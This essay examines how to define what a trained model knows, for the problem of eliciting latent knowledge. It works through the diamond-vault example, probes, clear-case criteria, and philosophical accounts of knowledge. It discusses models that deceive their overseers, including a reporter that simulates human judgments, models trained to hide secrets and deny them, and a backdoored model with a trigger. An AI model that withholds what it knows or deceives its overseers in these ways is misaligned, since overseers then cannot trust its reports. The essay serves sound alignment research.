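# Defining What a Trained Model Knows, for Eliciting Latent Knowledge

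## What eliciting latent knowledge asks for, and why it needs an account of knowing

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training an AI system to report what it knows, including facts that its overseers cannot check. Knowledge is latent when the system has it but does not show it in its ordinary outputs. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) restates the problem formally and makes explicit that this knowledge is hidden from whoever asks the questions, though not necessarily from the system. The problem's name and standard example come from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report of the Alignment Research Center (ARC).

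The example is a vault, full of sensors and actuators, that guards a diamond. The owner can watch the room through a camera but cannot work the actuators, so an AI works them. The AI is built around a predictor, a trained model that takes in the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and forecasts what the camera will show next. A search procedure runs many action sequences through the predictor, humans (or a model of their judgments) rate the forecast footage, and the vault carries out the sequence with the best rating. But the footage can also look good when a sequence ends with a fake diamond on the pedestal or a camera that no longer shows the room, and the search will pick such a sequence as readily as one that keeps the diamond safe. More cameras would help for a while, but Christiano and his co-authors do not want to rely on them, because a system that searches over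 complicated enough plans may find a way around those too.

Their proposal starts from the intuition that if the predictor correctly forecasts footage of a diamond because a fake will be sitting there, its computation must contain information about the fake. So one could add a reporter, a component that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still on the pedestal. The obvious way to train the reporter is to use situations simple enough for people to be sure of the answer, and hope that it keeps answering honestly in situations that people cannot follow.

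Christiano and colleagues show how this hope could fail by describing two reporters. The direct translator answers from the predictor's own representation of the situation, which may look nothing like a human's. For example, a person has a single variable for the diamond's location, but the predictor might have a separate variable for what is at each point in space. The direct translator finds the diamond among those points and reports the result in human terms. The human simulator predicts what a person would conclude from the footage and the action sequence alone, and gives that as its answer. The two reporters agree wherever people judge correctly, so they score equally well on correctly labelled training data, and it is an open question which of them training would produce. If the people labelling the data make mistakes, the human simulator scores better because it reproduces them.

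Richer data does not obviously help. If the person who ran the vault and planned the deception supplied the answers instead of an onlooker, a reporter that imitates this better-informed human would fit the new labels as well as one that reports what the predictor knows. The imitator would still fail once the predictor understood something that no human does. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) still uses the contrast between these two reporters to explain the problem.

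### A toy vault

A much smaller vault makes the difference exact. Let D = 1 if the diamond is present and T = 1 if there is a fake image of a diamond in front of the camera. Each has probability 1/2, and they are independent. The camera shows a diamond (C = 1) if D or T holds, and an empty pedestal (C = 0) otherwise. The predictor sees the starting state and the plan, which together settle both D and T, so it can compute the two before it outputs C. The human overseer sees only the camera and takes a diamond on the screen at face value. That gives four equally likely situations, with these answers to the question "Is the diamond there?":

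| D | T | C | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | no | no |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | yes | yes |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | yes | yes |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | no | yes |

The reporters give different answers only in the bottom row, where the diamond is gone and the fake is up, so a training set without that row cannot distinguish them. Including the row with labels from someone watching the camera is worse, because that person will wrongly label it "yes".

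Information theory gives a measure of how little the camera tells the overseer. The definitions here follow Pinkard and Waller (2022), in *A visual introduction to information theory*. An outcome of probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits, so learning something that rules out half of the probability is worth one bit. The entropy of a variable X is the average of this over its outcomes, H(X) = Σ p(x) log₂(1/p(x)), and it measures how uncertain X is before anyone looks. D is a fair coin, so H(D) = 1 bit. The conditional entropy H(D|C) is the uncertainty about D that remains, on average, after seeing C. Mutual information is the difference:

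I(D; C) = H(D) − H(D|C)

The camera shows an empty pedestal with probability 1/4, in which case the diamond is certainly gone and no uncertainty remains. It shows a diamond with probability 3/4, which leaves three equally likely situations, two of them with a real diamond. The probability of D is then 2/3, and the remaining uncertainty is (2/3) log₂(3/2) + (1/3) log₂ 3, or about 0.918 bits. So H(D|C) is 3/4 × 0.918 ≈ 0.689 bits, and the camera carries about 0.311 bits about the diamond, while the starting state and the plan carry the full 1 bit.

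The figure is an average of two unequal cases. The overseer can be certain the diamond is gone if the screen shows an empty pedestal, but seeing a diamond on the screen only raises the overseer's probability that it is there from 1/2 to 2/3.

### Weights, activations and probes

Suppose the toy predictor is a very small neural network. From the starting state and the plan, it computes two internal values, d and t, which match D and T. It then adds them and outputs C = 1 if the sum exceeds 1/2. Training fixes the network's weights, which are the same for every input. Here they are the multipliers on d and t (both 1), the threshold of 1/2, and the numbers used to compute d and t. The activations are the numbers the network computes while processing one input. In the bottom row of the table, they are d = 0 and t = 1.

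Information about a particular case, such as that this diamond is gone tonight, can only show up in the predictor's activations. If the predictor has learned a general fact, such as that a fake image fools a camera, that fact is in its weights. *Weight Oracles* (2026) therefore argues that methods that read activations describe what a model computes for a given input, but miss general abilities and hidden behaviours unless the investigator already knows which inputs to try.

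In a real network nobody has labelled the units d and t. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, explains that single units often respond to several unrelated things. Investigators therefore usually use a probe, a small classifier trained to read a property off the activations. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes the procedure. The investigator runs a trained model on a set of inputs, records the activations at some layer, labels each input with the property of interest, and trains the classifier to predict the labels from the activations. For example, the model might judge whether a text is favourable, and the property might be which words are nouns. The investigator measures success by the probe's accuracy on labelled examples.

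Probes can work very well. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues on a model with a hidden policy. The model behaved normally until a trigger in the prompt, such as a change of year, switched it to harmful behaviour. The experimenters took the model's average activations on prompts that affirmed doing something dangerous and subtracted the average on matched prompts that denied it. They then scored new inputs by how far their activations pointed in the resulting direction. A triggered input scored higher than an ordinary one more than 99% of the time, although the prompts used to find the direction need not contain the trigger.

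According to Belinkov, training a probe amounts to estimating the mutual information between the activations and the property. In the toy predictor, the activations carry a full bit about D, and a probe that reads d and ignores t recovers D every time, although the output C carries less than a third of a bit about D. But a successful probe shows only that the information is present, not whether the model uses it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) likewise warns that probes pick up correlations rather than causes.

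A probe also needs labels, so it has the same problem as the reporter. If we train a probe on the first three rows of the table, "d" fits the labels perfectly, but so does "d or t", which is what the camera shows.

### What a definition of knowing is for

Suppose the reporter says that the diamond is there when it is not. This can happen in at least two ways. The predictor may have misread the plan and computed d = 1, in which case the reporter honestly passed on a mistake. Or the predictor may have computed d = 0 and t = 1, and the reporter said "yes" anyway. An answer of "I don't know" is ambiguous in the same way, since it may describe the predictor's state fairly or withhold information the predictor has. The person asking sees the same words whether the answer is honest or evasive, because the difference lies in what the model knew. Telling the two apart, or telling whether a training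 method has worked, therefore requires some account of what it means for a model to know something.

The problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is stated in terms of what the model knows. Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, a call for solutions, asks for honest answers to straightforward questions whose right answer is "unambiguous and known by the model". The 2021 report counts a method as successful if the trained model never gives an answer that it unambiguously knows to be worse than another, but the report deliberately leaves knowledge undefined and works from clear cases. In the toy vault, it is easy to tell what the predictor knows because its units came with names. When there are billions of weights and no names, it is harder to say what "the predictor's own picture" refers to.

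One requirement for a definition that could do this job is that carrying information about a fact must not be enough for knowing it. A sheet of paper with the starting state and the plan written on it carries a full bit of information about D, because the two together determine whether the diamond is there. So does a network that only copies its input from layer to layer. If carrying the information were enough, the paper would know whether the diamond is there, and every predictor would know every consequence of its input. Any wrong answer to a question the input settles would then count as a lie, so the definition could not distinguish ignorant answers from evasive ones.

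At the other extreme, knowledge cannot just be what the model says. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three families of language models to have a piece of knowledge, apply it, and deny having it when asked directly. One wrote replies that fitted a female user while denying that it knew the user's gender. If knowing required saying so, this model would not know the user's gender, and its replies would fit only by luck. The researchers got the secret out most reliably by writing the opening words of an answer themselves and letting the model continue. This also shows why speech is a poor criterion, since whether the same model counted as knowing would depend on how its answer began. *Split Personality Training* (2026) summarises earlier work on a milder case, in which simple probes recovered correct answers from the activations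 of models whose outputs were wrong.

A definition must also leave room for mistakes. Let the plan remove the diamond and put up the fake, and let the predictor misread it and compute d = 1 and t = 0. It forecasts a diamond on camera, and the forecast comes true. The direct translator says "yes", which is false and also exactly what it ought to say. Christiano and colleagues accept this: where the predictor itself is fooled, the honest reporter gets the answer wrong. It follows that nobody can grade a reporter simply by comparing its answers with the facts, even where the facts are available. A model's picture of the world has to be something that can be false, and a definition has to say what makes it *that* picture when the world is otherwise. (Strictly, a false picture is not knowledge at all, which is a reason to wonder whether knowledge is the right target.)

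Finally, the definition has to apply to a real network that nobody designed by hand, not only to a two-unit predictor whose designer can say what each unit stands for. It should specify what to measure in such a network and what result would count against the claim that the model knows. Present tools fall short of this. According to Barez and colleagues, a successful probe does not justify claiming that a model uses a property, and a failed one does not show that the property is absent.

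*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) proposes four standards for counting something inside a language model as a representation of belief: it should be accurate, it should be coherent, it should work the same way across different subjects, and the model should use it. Accuracy and coherence alone are not sufficient, since many internal structures are likely to be roughly coherent without being what the model believes. If the representation works the same way across subjects, an investigator who finds it where the answers can be checked could also read it where they can't, which is the overseer's situation in the bottom row of the table.

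## Working from clear cases without a definition

In an appendix to their 2021 report, Christiano and colleagues explain why they leave knowledge undefined. They do not really expect a formal definition until somebody has solved the problem itself, and until then they use human judgment as the final test of whether a model knew something. They call this unsatisfying but defend it on practical grounds. The methods they examine all fail in cases where nobody would seriously doubt what the model knows, so a more precise definition would not have changed their conclusion about any of the methods.

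The verdicts come from a kind of game in which a "builder" proposes a way of training the reporter, and a "breaker" describes a predictor and a situation for which the method could produce a reporter that gives a bad answer. One such situation is enough to rule out the method, even if it is unlikely, because the aim is a method that works in the worst case. The breaker also stipulates how the predictor works inside, so the human judges read a description of a predictor whose parts are already labeled and do not have to work out what a real network is doing.

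### What a counterexample has to show

The breaker has to argue that the model understands the question, that its answer is unambiguously wrong, and that it knows the answer is wrong. A model that can predict how people would answer almost any hypothetical question about diamonds and rooms understands "Is the diamond still in the room?" well enough. For the answer to be unambiguously wrong, the question should usually be about something concrete, and the situation should be a central example of what the question asks about. A thief who quickly swaps the diamond for a fake and runs off with it is a central example of robbery, unlike one who replaces its carbon atoms one by one over many years. The best sign that the model knows its answer is wrong is that it correctly predicts the visible consequences of an event while denying that the event took place.

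Seven informal criteria fill this in. Christiano and his co-authors do not offer them as necessary conditions for knowledge, and do not know how to test them on an arbitrary system, but they regard a case that meets all seven as compelling evidence against a method. The toy vault shows what the criteria amount to. Take the bottom row of its table, where the diamond is gone and the fake is up, and suppose that a reporter trained on the other three rows answers "yes" to "Is the diamond there?". (The loss, below, is the penalty for errors that training tries to reduce.)

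1. The question is unambiguously about something in the world, both for this input and for all the relevant training examples. Here it is about D, which is either 0 or 1. A vault where half a diamond sometimes lay on the pedestal would not pass.
2. The answer given and the better answer are very different. "Yes" and "no" are. If the reporter gave probabilities, an answer of 0.66 where 0.67 was better would not count.
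3. The thing has observable effects, and people roughly understand them. The owner knows that a diamond on the pedestal shows up on camera. The owner need not know about the fake, since the criterion allows for other influences on the footage that people don't understand.
4. The model understands how people use the relevant words, and would answer correctly wherever people can judge correctly, if that lowered its loss. The toy predictor has no language at all, so this half of the criterion has to be stipulation. The reporter does answer correctly in the first three rows.
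5. The thing is relevant to the loss, in the sense that the best output depends on it. With no fake up, the camera shows a diamond exactly when there is one, so a predictor that ignored D would forecast badly.
6. Some feature of the computation robustly correlates with the thing, and this correlation is causally responsible for a lower loss. The unit d always matches D. If we replaced d with a coin toss, the forecast would be wrong a quarter of the time instead of never.
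7. On this input in particular, the model's output gets a significantly lower loss than it would have if the wrong answer had been the better one, and it does so because of the feature in criterion 6.

The bottom row fails criterion 7. The predictor correctly forecasts that the screen will show a diamond. If the real diamond had still been there, the screen would have shown a diamond with or without the fake, so the same forecast would have been right. The diamond's absence therefore does not make the predictor more accurate on this input.

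If the question is instead "Is there a fake in front of the camera?", the human simulator answers "no", because a person who takes the screen at face value would. With the diamond gone and no fake, the screen would show an empty pedestal. The forecast, which unit t produces, is therefore right only because the fake is up. So for the same network on the same input, the question about the fake meets criterion 7 and the question about the diamond does not.

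Most people would say that this predictor knows both facts. That doesn't contradict the criteria, since none of them is necessary, but fewer things count as knowledge under the list than under intuition. The same is true of the full-sized vault if the fake is perfect, because then nothing in the footage depends on whether the diamond is real. A breaker who wants to meet all seven criteria would do better to ask about the tampering, or to suppose that the fake has a faint glint that the predictor foresees and the owner overlooks. A real diamond would then have looked different, so the question about the diamond would meet the criteria too.

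Later definitions mostly try to sharpen one of the last three criteria. "Robustly correlates" leaves open how strong the correlation must be, across which situations, and who must be able to read it. Definitions based on mutual information, on what a simple decoder can read and on the cost of extraction each settle part of this, and a definition that requires the fact to hold in every situation compatible with the machine's state is a demand for correlation without exceptions. "Causally responsible" is the starting point for definitions based on what the computation uses, which investigators can test by changing an internal state by hand. Relevance to the loss, together with the "because" in criterion 7, leads to definitions that look for the fact in the explanation of a prediction. (The 2021 report's own proposal to examine the "reasons" why a reporter's answers are consistent belongs here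 as well.)

### Narrow elicitation

Much of the clarity comes from restricting the questions. Christiano and his co-authors aim only at narrow elicitation, which means getting answers to questions that already make sense to a person and whose right answer would be unambiguous to someone who understood what was happening. "Is the diamond in the room?" is a narrow question even if a theft exploits physics that no human understands. If people lack the concepts to ask about an event, the model may attribute it to chance.

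Some border cases help show where the restriction falls. Suppose an AI represents the world as constantly changing fields, with no lasting objects, and someone asks whether this is the chair they sat on a minute ago. The AI should say yes, because in the person's picture of the world, its being the same chair explains why it looks practically identical at 7:05 and 7:06. If somebody secretly swapped the chair for a lookalike at 7:05, the answer "this is the same chair and nothing has happened to it" would be plainly wrong. Now suppose somebody instead replaced the chair one tiny piece at a time over that minute. People can argue about whether it is still the same chair, but "nothing has happened to it" is just as wrong as before. There can be a definite answer to why the chair looks the same even if it is unsettled whether it is the same chair.

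In a similar case, an AI has to make a strawberry from scratch and put it on a plate, so it assembles something out of atoms. Narrow elicitation requires the AI to distinguish an object that came off a strawberry plant from one that came about in some way the person has no concept of. If the object came off a plant, the person can ask where the plant came from, and so on back to a plant that existed before the AI did anything strange. Narrow elicitation does not require a correct answer to "Is that really a strawberry?", since it is unclear which arrangements of atoms count.

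Miasma is a harder case, in which the AI explains influenza by viruses and its overseers explain it by bad air. If ten guests fall ill after a party, the AI should probably say that miasma was present, because something real produces the pattern that people use the word for. If someone poisoned the guests, the AI should say that there was no miasma, although the overseers might infer it from the same pattern. But Christiano and colleagues would not accept any case about miasma as a serious counterexample, because the human theory is too poor to make unambiguous claims. So how narrow a question is depends on who asks it. A question that is clear to people with good concepts may be hopelessly unclear to people with bad ones, and people do not always know whether their concepts are good.

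The restriction also means that narrow elicitation cannot distinguish noise from a clever plan that works by means people don't understand. Suppose tiny machines in a man's brain make him say "seven" when a friend asks for a random number. "It was random" is an acceptable explanation, because people have no finer account of such choices. If the machines make him say "Paris" when the friend asks for the capital of France, however, it is wrong to explain that he learned it at school. Proponents of narrow elicitation hope to deal with subtle manipulation in other ways, and they still think there is a good chance that narrow answers would be enough to deploy powerful AI safely. They reason that the hard questions can wait if AI systems keep people safe and give them time, and that something has already gone wrong by the time it is debatable whether people are alive and healthy.

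### Clear cases in experiments

In a thought experiment, one can stipulate what the model knows, but experimenters have to create a model that has that knowledge. They usually do this with a model organism, a model that they train to have a certain property so that they can test methods on it.

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, trained models to make systematic errors only in certain contexts. They wrote 12 sets of two-choice questions, on subjects such as arithmetic, geography and the mood of a review, each with correct labels and a second set of labels that followed a wrong but plausible rule. The models learned to answer correctly if the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to follow the wrong rule if it contained "Bob". Training eight language models on each set of questions produced 96 quirky models. Such a model arguably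 knows the correct answer even when it answers wrongly for Bob, because it answers the same question correctly when the name is Alice.

The most demanding test trained probes only on the easiest quarter of the questions, with Alice in the prompt, and applied them to the hardest quarter, with Bob in the prompt. The score is the chance that a probe ranks a random true example above a random false one, so guessing scores 0.5. A probe that learned from Bob's labels scored 0.53 against the truth, while one that learned from correct labels on Alice's prompts scored 0.87. The best probe in the demanding test scored 0.79, recovering about three quarters of the gap between them. When the questions did not get harder, the best method recovered 89% of the gap. Mallen and colleagues also built an anomaly detector that learned only from Alice's easy questions, and it distinguished Bob's hard questions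 from Alice's hard ones with a score of 0.95.

These experiments show a small version of the contrast between the direct translator and the human simulator. On Alice's prompts, the correct answer is the same as what the model is about to output, so training on them doesn't determine which of the two a probe will track. When the name changed to Bob, probes on middle layers mostly tracked the truth, but probes on later layers sometimes tracked the output instead.

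A quirky model is a less clear case of knowing than it seems. To answer as Bob in addition, the model must check whether a proposed sum equals the true sum with its first digit raised by one, which it can hardly do without something like the true sum. But Bob judges a review by whether it contains any word from a list of 2,000 positive words, and judges whether one sentence contradicts another by looking for words such as "not" and "never". The truth is irrelevant to the loss on those prompts, so criteria 5 to 7 give no reason to say that the model knows it there. Still, the best probe recovered 92% of the gap on reviews and 86% on contradictions, compared with 81% on addition. Presumably the models still work out the mood of a review because their original training led them to, even when the task doesn't require it. We would need a definition to decide whether that counts as knowing the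 answer while answering as Bob.

Cywiński and colleagues designed their experiments to test whether a model uses the fact it keeps secret. Besides the model that knows and denies the user's gender, they trained one to give hints about a secret word, such as "gold", that never appears in its training data, and another to obey an encoded instruction (to reply in Polish, for example) without revealing it. They then gave each model a separate task that requires the secret. The gender model answered two-choice questions whose right answer depends only on the user's gender. The original models did about as well as chance, while the trained ones did nearly as well as an original model that had the secret in its prompt.

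A smaller language model then tried to guess the secrets. When the secret-keeping model's replies began with openings written for it, the guesser succeeded more than 90% of the time for the gender and the encoded instruction, but mostly failed for the secret word. Tools that read activations helped less. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse a direct question without consulting the secret, so the secret may not be active during the refusal. Criterion 7 leads to the same conclusion about a direct question, because "I don't know your gender" would have been equally good output if the user had been a man. The model has the fact somewhere, since it uses it for other questions, but its activations on this input may not contain it.

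Success with a model whose hidden knowledge is easy to elicit proves little about a method. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues, October 2026) therefore introduces a harder test, a model that withholds information its overseer would probably miss and resists many attempts to elicit it.

### How much clear cases can settle

ELK exists because people can't judge for themselves whether the diamond is there, but we can still appeal to human judgment here. The owner has to judge the vault from the footage, while the person who referees the builder and the breaker has a full description of both the vault and the predictor. Christiano and colleagues work out a detailed example that shows how much this description helps. The world is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by fixed rules. The humans in it see only how many cells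 are alive in large blocks, and think in terms of objects, such as a thing of size 5 that moves diagonally. The predictor tracks the individual cells. The right reporter adds up the probability of every history of the grid in which the cell pattern for that object appears at the place and time in question, while the human simulator infers the object from the counts.

Nobody will dispute what this predictor knows, but that is because the example comes with a table that matches objects to cell patterns. Christiano and his co-authors admit that they have no precise way to specify such a correspondence in general, and no argument that there always is one. I don't think this makes human judgment circular as a standard for methods. A method that is supposed to work for every predictor has to work for this one, and it does not get to see the table. It would be circular as a test of a real network,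 where the table is the thing one is looking for. (Whether there is always a fact for the judgment to get right is a further dispute.)

Failing a clear case is also much more informative than passing one. Christiano and colleagues suggest that a method with no unambiguous failures may be good enough for safe deployment. This is more plausible than it sounds, because their clear cases include ones nobody can check, such as the theft that exploits unknown physics. If a method got every clear case right, little would be left to worry about within narrow elicitation. But experiments can only include cases where the experimenter knows the answer. In the toy vault, "d or t" passes all the cases an experimenter can check and fails the one that matters. Even complete success on clear cases would not determine what a reporter should answer when the predictor assigns the fake a 60% probability, or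 when it has all the premises but has never drawn the conclusion.

A separate worry, for which there is decent evidence, is that knowledge experimenters put into a model may not resemble knowledge it picked up in ordinary training. In an early draft, Cywiński and colleagues trained two of their three kinds of model without mixing in unrelated conversations. The activations became biased towards the secret, and tools that read them worked unrealistically well on the model with the secret word. They warn that secrets that arise more naturally may be spread more widely through a network. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Fornasiere and colleagues built a suite of model organisms to study this kind of problem, and found that how easy a model organism is to interpret depends strongly on how it was trained.

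One response is to look for models that already withhold something. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) uses Chinese language models whose developers trained them to avoid politically sensitive subjects. Asked about the Tiananmen protests or Falun Gong, these models often give false answers but occasionally give true ones, which suggests that they have the knowledge. The test has 90 questions and more than 1,500 facts. These cases are more natural but less clear, because the facts come from a different model of similar ability. When a censored model leaves out a fact, it may be suppressing it or may never have learned it.

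The reply that present methods fail unambiguously still holds, at least for these tests. Casademunt and colleagues found that no technique eliminated the false answers. They also found that a censored model, asked to classify its own answers as true or false, did nearly as well as an uncensored one. When a model gives a false answer and can then correctly classify it as false, the failure is about as clear as it could be, and we can identify it without a definition of what the model knows.

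The reply is weaker when the question is how close a method comes to success, or which of two methods is better. Scoring a method requires some measure of how much there was to elicit. Mallen and colleagues used a probe trained on correct labels, Cywiński and colleagues checked performance on a task that requires the secret, and Casademunt and colleagues used another model's list of facts. These measures are rough definitions of what a model knows, and they can conflict. A quirky model answering as Bob knows the true mood of a review by the probe's standard, but may not know it if knowing means using the information.

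## Knowledge as information stored in a physical object

When a probe recovers the true mood of a review from a model that is answering as Bob, it shows that the model's state carries information about the mood. On the simplest definition of knowledge, a thing knows a fact if its physical state carries information about that fact. Alex Flint, an independent researcher, explored how well this definition works in *The accumulation of knowledge* (2021), a series of posts on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI alignment research. Flint imagines a sealed system in which someone points to one region and claims that knowledge is accumulating there, and asks what that claim means in physical terms.

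Flint's motive is close to that of ELK. The opening post, *Problems facing a correspondence theory of knowledge* (2021), gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that unexpectedly learns how the people in the house behave. Its owner would want to know what it has learned but cannot rely on questioning a machine that may be deceiving them, so the definition of knowledge has to apply to the machine's internals. Flint wants conditions that are both necessary and sufficient, and that do not take "agent" or "computer" as basic terms. He tries four definitions and rejects all of them.

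### Resemblance

The first definition is that knowledge accumulates in a region as the region comes to resemble the whole system more closely. For example, a chart on an old sailing ship accumulates knowledge as its inked line gets closer to the shape of the coast. To measure resemblance, Flint compares the brightness of each point on the chart with the brightness of the corresponding point on the land. The two resemble each other if one helps to predict the other. The same method would work for figurines on a military planning table if one plotted their positions against those of real cities.

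The definition fails if the chart is a file in a computer's memory. The pattern of charges in the memory still depends on the shape of the coast, but it does not look like a coast, and nobody could discover the relation by inspecting both once. Flint concludes that no measure of resemblance based on a single state of the system can give necessary and sufficient conditions. Neural networks have the same problem, since a unit with the value 1 does not look like a diamond.

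### Mutual information

The obvious fix is to look at many states. Suppose a computer with a camera searches a shipping container for an object and stores its location. If we repeat this many times with the object in different places, the computer's state will vary with the location, however the computer encodes it. Flint's next definition is therefore that knowledge accumulates in a region when the mutual information between the region and the rest of the system increases over time.

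But this definition counts far too many things as having knowledge. The light that reaches the camera also falls on the computer's case, where each photon might excite an electron or break a chemical bond. Over many runs, the microscopic state of the case will also correlate with the object's location, so by this definition the case may know as much about the location as the computer does. Likewise, a rock orbiting the Earth absorbs photons that have bounced off the Earth, and these carry an enormous amount of information about human affairs.

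One reader objected that the amount of information depends on what else is uncertain. In the vault example, suppose the diamond leaves a mark on the case (M = 1 if D = 1), but stray light, N, flips the mark at random half the time. M is then 1 with probability 1/2 whether or not the diamond is there, so I(D; M) = 0, and only someone who knew N could infer D from the mark. I think the case may therefore carry much less information than a count of photons suggests. The objection does not fix the definition, though, because noise removes all the information only if it masks the mark perfectly. If the stray light also leaves a trace elsewhere on the case, the case as a whole carries the full bit again.

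Self-knowledge causes a different problem. A computer that examines its own processor with an electron microscope and draws a circuit diagram is learning about itself. But for any variable X,

I(X; X) = H(X) − H(X|X) = H(X)

because no uncertainty about X remains once X is given. The computer therefore had all the information about itself that it could have before it switched on the microscope, and so does a rock. Comparing the computer with the whole container, itself included, gives H(X) again, since the state of the whole fixes the state of the part.

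In the comments on the opening post, duck_master nonetheless argues that mutual information is basically the right definition. On this view, what an object knows depends on how finely we describe it. The rock knows about human affairs if we describe it as a quantum object, but not if we describe it only as a lump of stone with a certain composition and some large cracks, because that description leaves out the marks made by photons.

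Another reader recommended starting with basic definitions and building up. An object would know about anything it shares information with, so a screw would know how to fit a threaded hole. Information could then be called accessible, relative to a goal, if gaining it makes the object better at reaching that goal. Flint liked the simplicity of this approach but pointed out that it requires a definition of a goal.

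Both replies are consistent, but they leave open how to choose the description or goal, which is the hard part. The owner of the vacuum cleaner wants to know whether to switch it off. Being told that the machine, described in enough detail, knows about everything that has ever shone light on it doesn't help the owner decide.

### Digital abstraction layers

Flint next looks for a level of description determined by the physics. A digital abstraction layer groups the detailed physical states of a system into high-level states, so that the current high-level state is enough to predict the next one. In a computer, for example, many arrangements of electrons count as a "high" memory cell and many others as a "low" one. Anyone who knows which cells are high and which are low can predict what the computer will do next without knowing where the electrons are.

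For most groupings, the current group doesn't determine the next one. Suppose we group the boards in the Game of Life by whether each row has an odd or an even number of live cells. The next group depends on where the live cells are, and we can't work that out from the current group.

Under the revised definition, knowledge accumulates in the region when the high-level states of such a layer inside it gain mutual information with the low-level states of the whole system. This excludes the computer's casing and the rock, because the marks photons leave on them do not form such a layer. The definition also handles self-knowledge, because the computer's memory gains information about the detailed state of its processor as the computer draws the diagram.

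A data recorder is a counterexample to this definition. A computer that stores every frame from a camera gains more information than a person who forgets most of what they see but can build models of their surroundings and act on them. Or suppose the vacuum cleaner derives a model of human psychology from its recordings and then deletes them. By this definition it has lost knowledge, although its owner should be much more concerned about the model than about the recordings. Turning observations into a usable model ought to count as gaining knowledge, but mutual information cannot increase without new observations.

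duck_master suggests that information becomes usable when its representation is simple enough, and one might see the model as simpler than the recordings. Flint replies with the example of a piece of wood on which someone has carved the Moon's position over many nights. The carving is very simple, but it is much less useful than a textbook of Newtonian mechanics.

Chloe Thompson, another commenter, proposes measuring what a region r contains about x by K(x) − K(x|r). Here K(x) is the length of the shortest program that outputs x, and K(x|r) is the length of the shortest one that does so when given r. Thompson soon had doubts, because a short program can take a very long time to run, and because this measure is on average close to ordinary mutual information. (Definitions that limit the decoder, instead of measuring the length of a program, are a separate family.)

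### Precipitation of action

The recorder does nothing with its data, so Flint's last candidate definition involves action. Under the definition in *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action* (2021), knowledge accumulates when an entity's actions become increasingly fine-tuned to a particular configuration of its environment. For example, a computer searching for a satellite might have only enough power to send it one message. At first, the computer's chance of success is about the same wherever the satellite is. As it narrows down the position, it becomes likely to succeed if its estimate is right and likely to fail if the satellite is anywhere else. Gaining knowledge therefore makes the computer less robust to different ways the world could be.

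This suggests testing an agent by letting it spend some time in one environment, "kidnapping" it into a similar one, and comparing its performance there with how it would have done had it started there. The worse the kidnapped agent does by comparison, across many such environments, the more knowledge it had accumulated.

A go-kart that uses a camera to plan for a right turn will do badly if someone suddenly replaces the turn with a left one, but one that drives straight until it hits a wall and then corrects its course will do equally well either way. Adding a hard disk that records all the second go-kart's sensor data doesn't change how well it does, so the recorder no longer counts as having much knowledge.

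To try the test on the toy vault, we have the predictor compute d = 0 and t = 1, then swap the vault for another before the forecast comes true. The forecast that the screen will show a diamond is now wrong if the new vault has neither a diamond nor a fake, but still right if it has both. The test therefore detects knowledge of the fake but not of the missing diamond, which agrees with criterion 7 from the clear cases.

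In Flint's counterexample, a ship's crew draws an accurate map of a coastline, but the ship sinks before anyone uses the map. No action depended on the map, so by this definition no knowledge accumulated, even though anyone who boarded the ship could have watched it accumulate. A commenter called Pattern sees no problem, since the ship acquired information and then lost it. Flint replies that if knowledge depends on the actions that follow, the ship never acquired any knowledge.

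This counterexample matters for ELK because a vacuum cleaner with a detailed model of human psychology is worrying even if it has not yet acted on that model.

One could try to require only the ability to act on information, rather than action itself. The commenter johnswentworth treats a lack of information as a constraint on action. For example, a medieval smith who can't distinguish two kinds of iron has to treat them the same way, and a piece of paper with a different symbol for each kind removes that constraint. Charlie Steiner similarly says that people call the ship's map knowledge because they expect somebody nearby to be able to read maps.

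But if the sunken map contains knowledge, it is hard to deny that the recorder does too. A comment on *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action* points out that one could also retrieve the go-kart's hard disk and find accurate recordings. Both the map and the disk contain knowledge unless it has to be available to an agent, in which case neither does. They still differ in how much computation one must do before using them to steer.

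The same commenter proposes a definition relative to an agent. A region R contains accessible knowledge about X for an agent A to the extent that A can make its behaviour depend on X by observing R and not X directly. For a navigator, a map contains more accessible knowledge of a coast than 10,000 hours of video, because the navigator would have to work through the video first. The commenter sees a difficulty with a navigator on the other side of the world, who has no use for the map and could not be made to use it without a change of goal.

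Flint resists making knowledge entirely relative to a reader. An alien artifact inscribed with deep facts about the universe, in a form that any intelligent species could decode, seems objectively different from an ordinary rock. In ELK, relativity is easier to accept because there is always a reader, the reporter. But it matters whether we mean knowledge for the reporter or for the predictor. If the predictor stores recordings that only a very clever reporter could interpret, that reporter can learn something from them that the predictor could never have used. A reporter that failed to learn it would not be hiding anything the predictor knew.

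### Dretske's account

About forty years earlier, the philosopher Fred Dretske also started from information but put a further condition on the knower. Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, defines what a single signal conveys, where mutual information is an average over all of them. A signal r carries the information that F is the case if

P(F | r, k) = 1, while P(F | k) < 1

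where k is what the receiver already knows. In the toy vault, an empty pedestal on the screen carries the information that the diamond is gone, but a diamond on the screen does not carry the information that the diamond is there, since it could be a fake.

Dretske has several reasons for requiring a probability of exactly 1. If 0.9 were enough, a signal that made F and G each 0.91 probable could carry the information that F and the information that G, but not the information that both hold. Information could also be lost along a chain of signals even though every link passed it on, because probabilities of 0.91 at two successive links can leave less than 0.9 overall. And someone who draws a ball unseen from a bag with 94 red balls and 6 white ones does not know that it is red.

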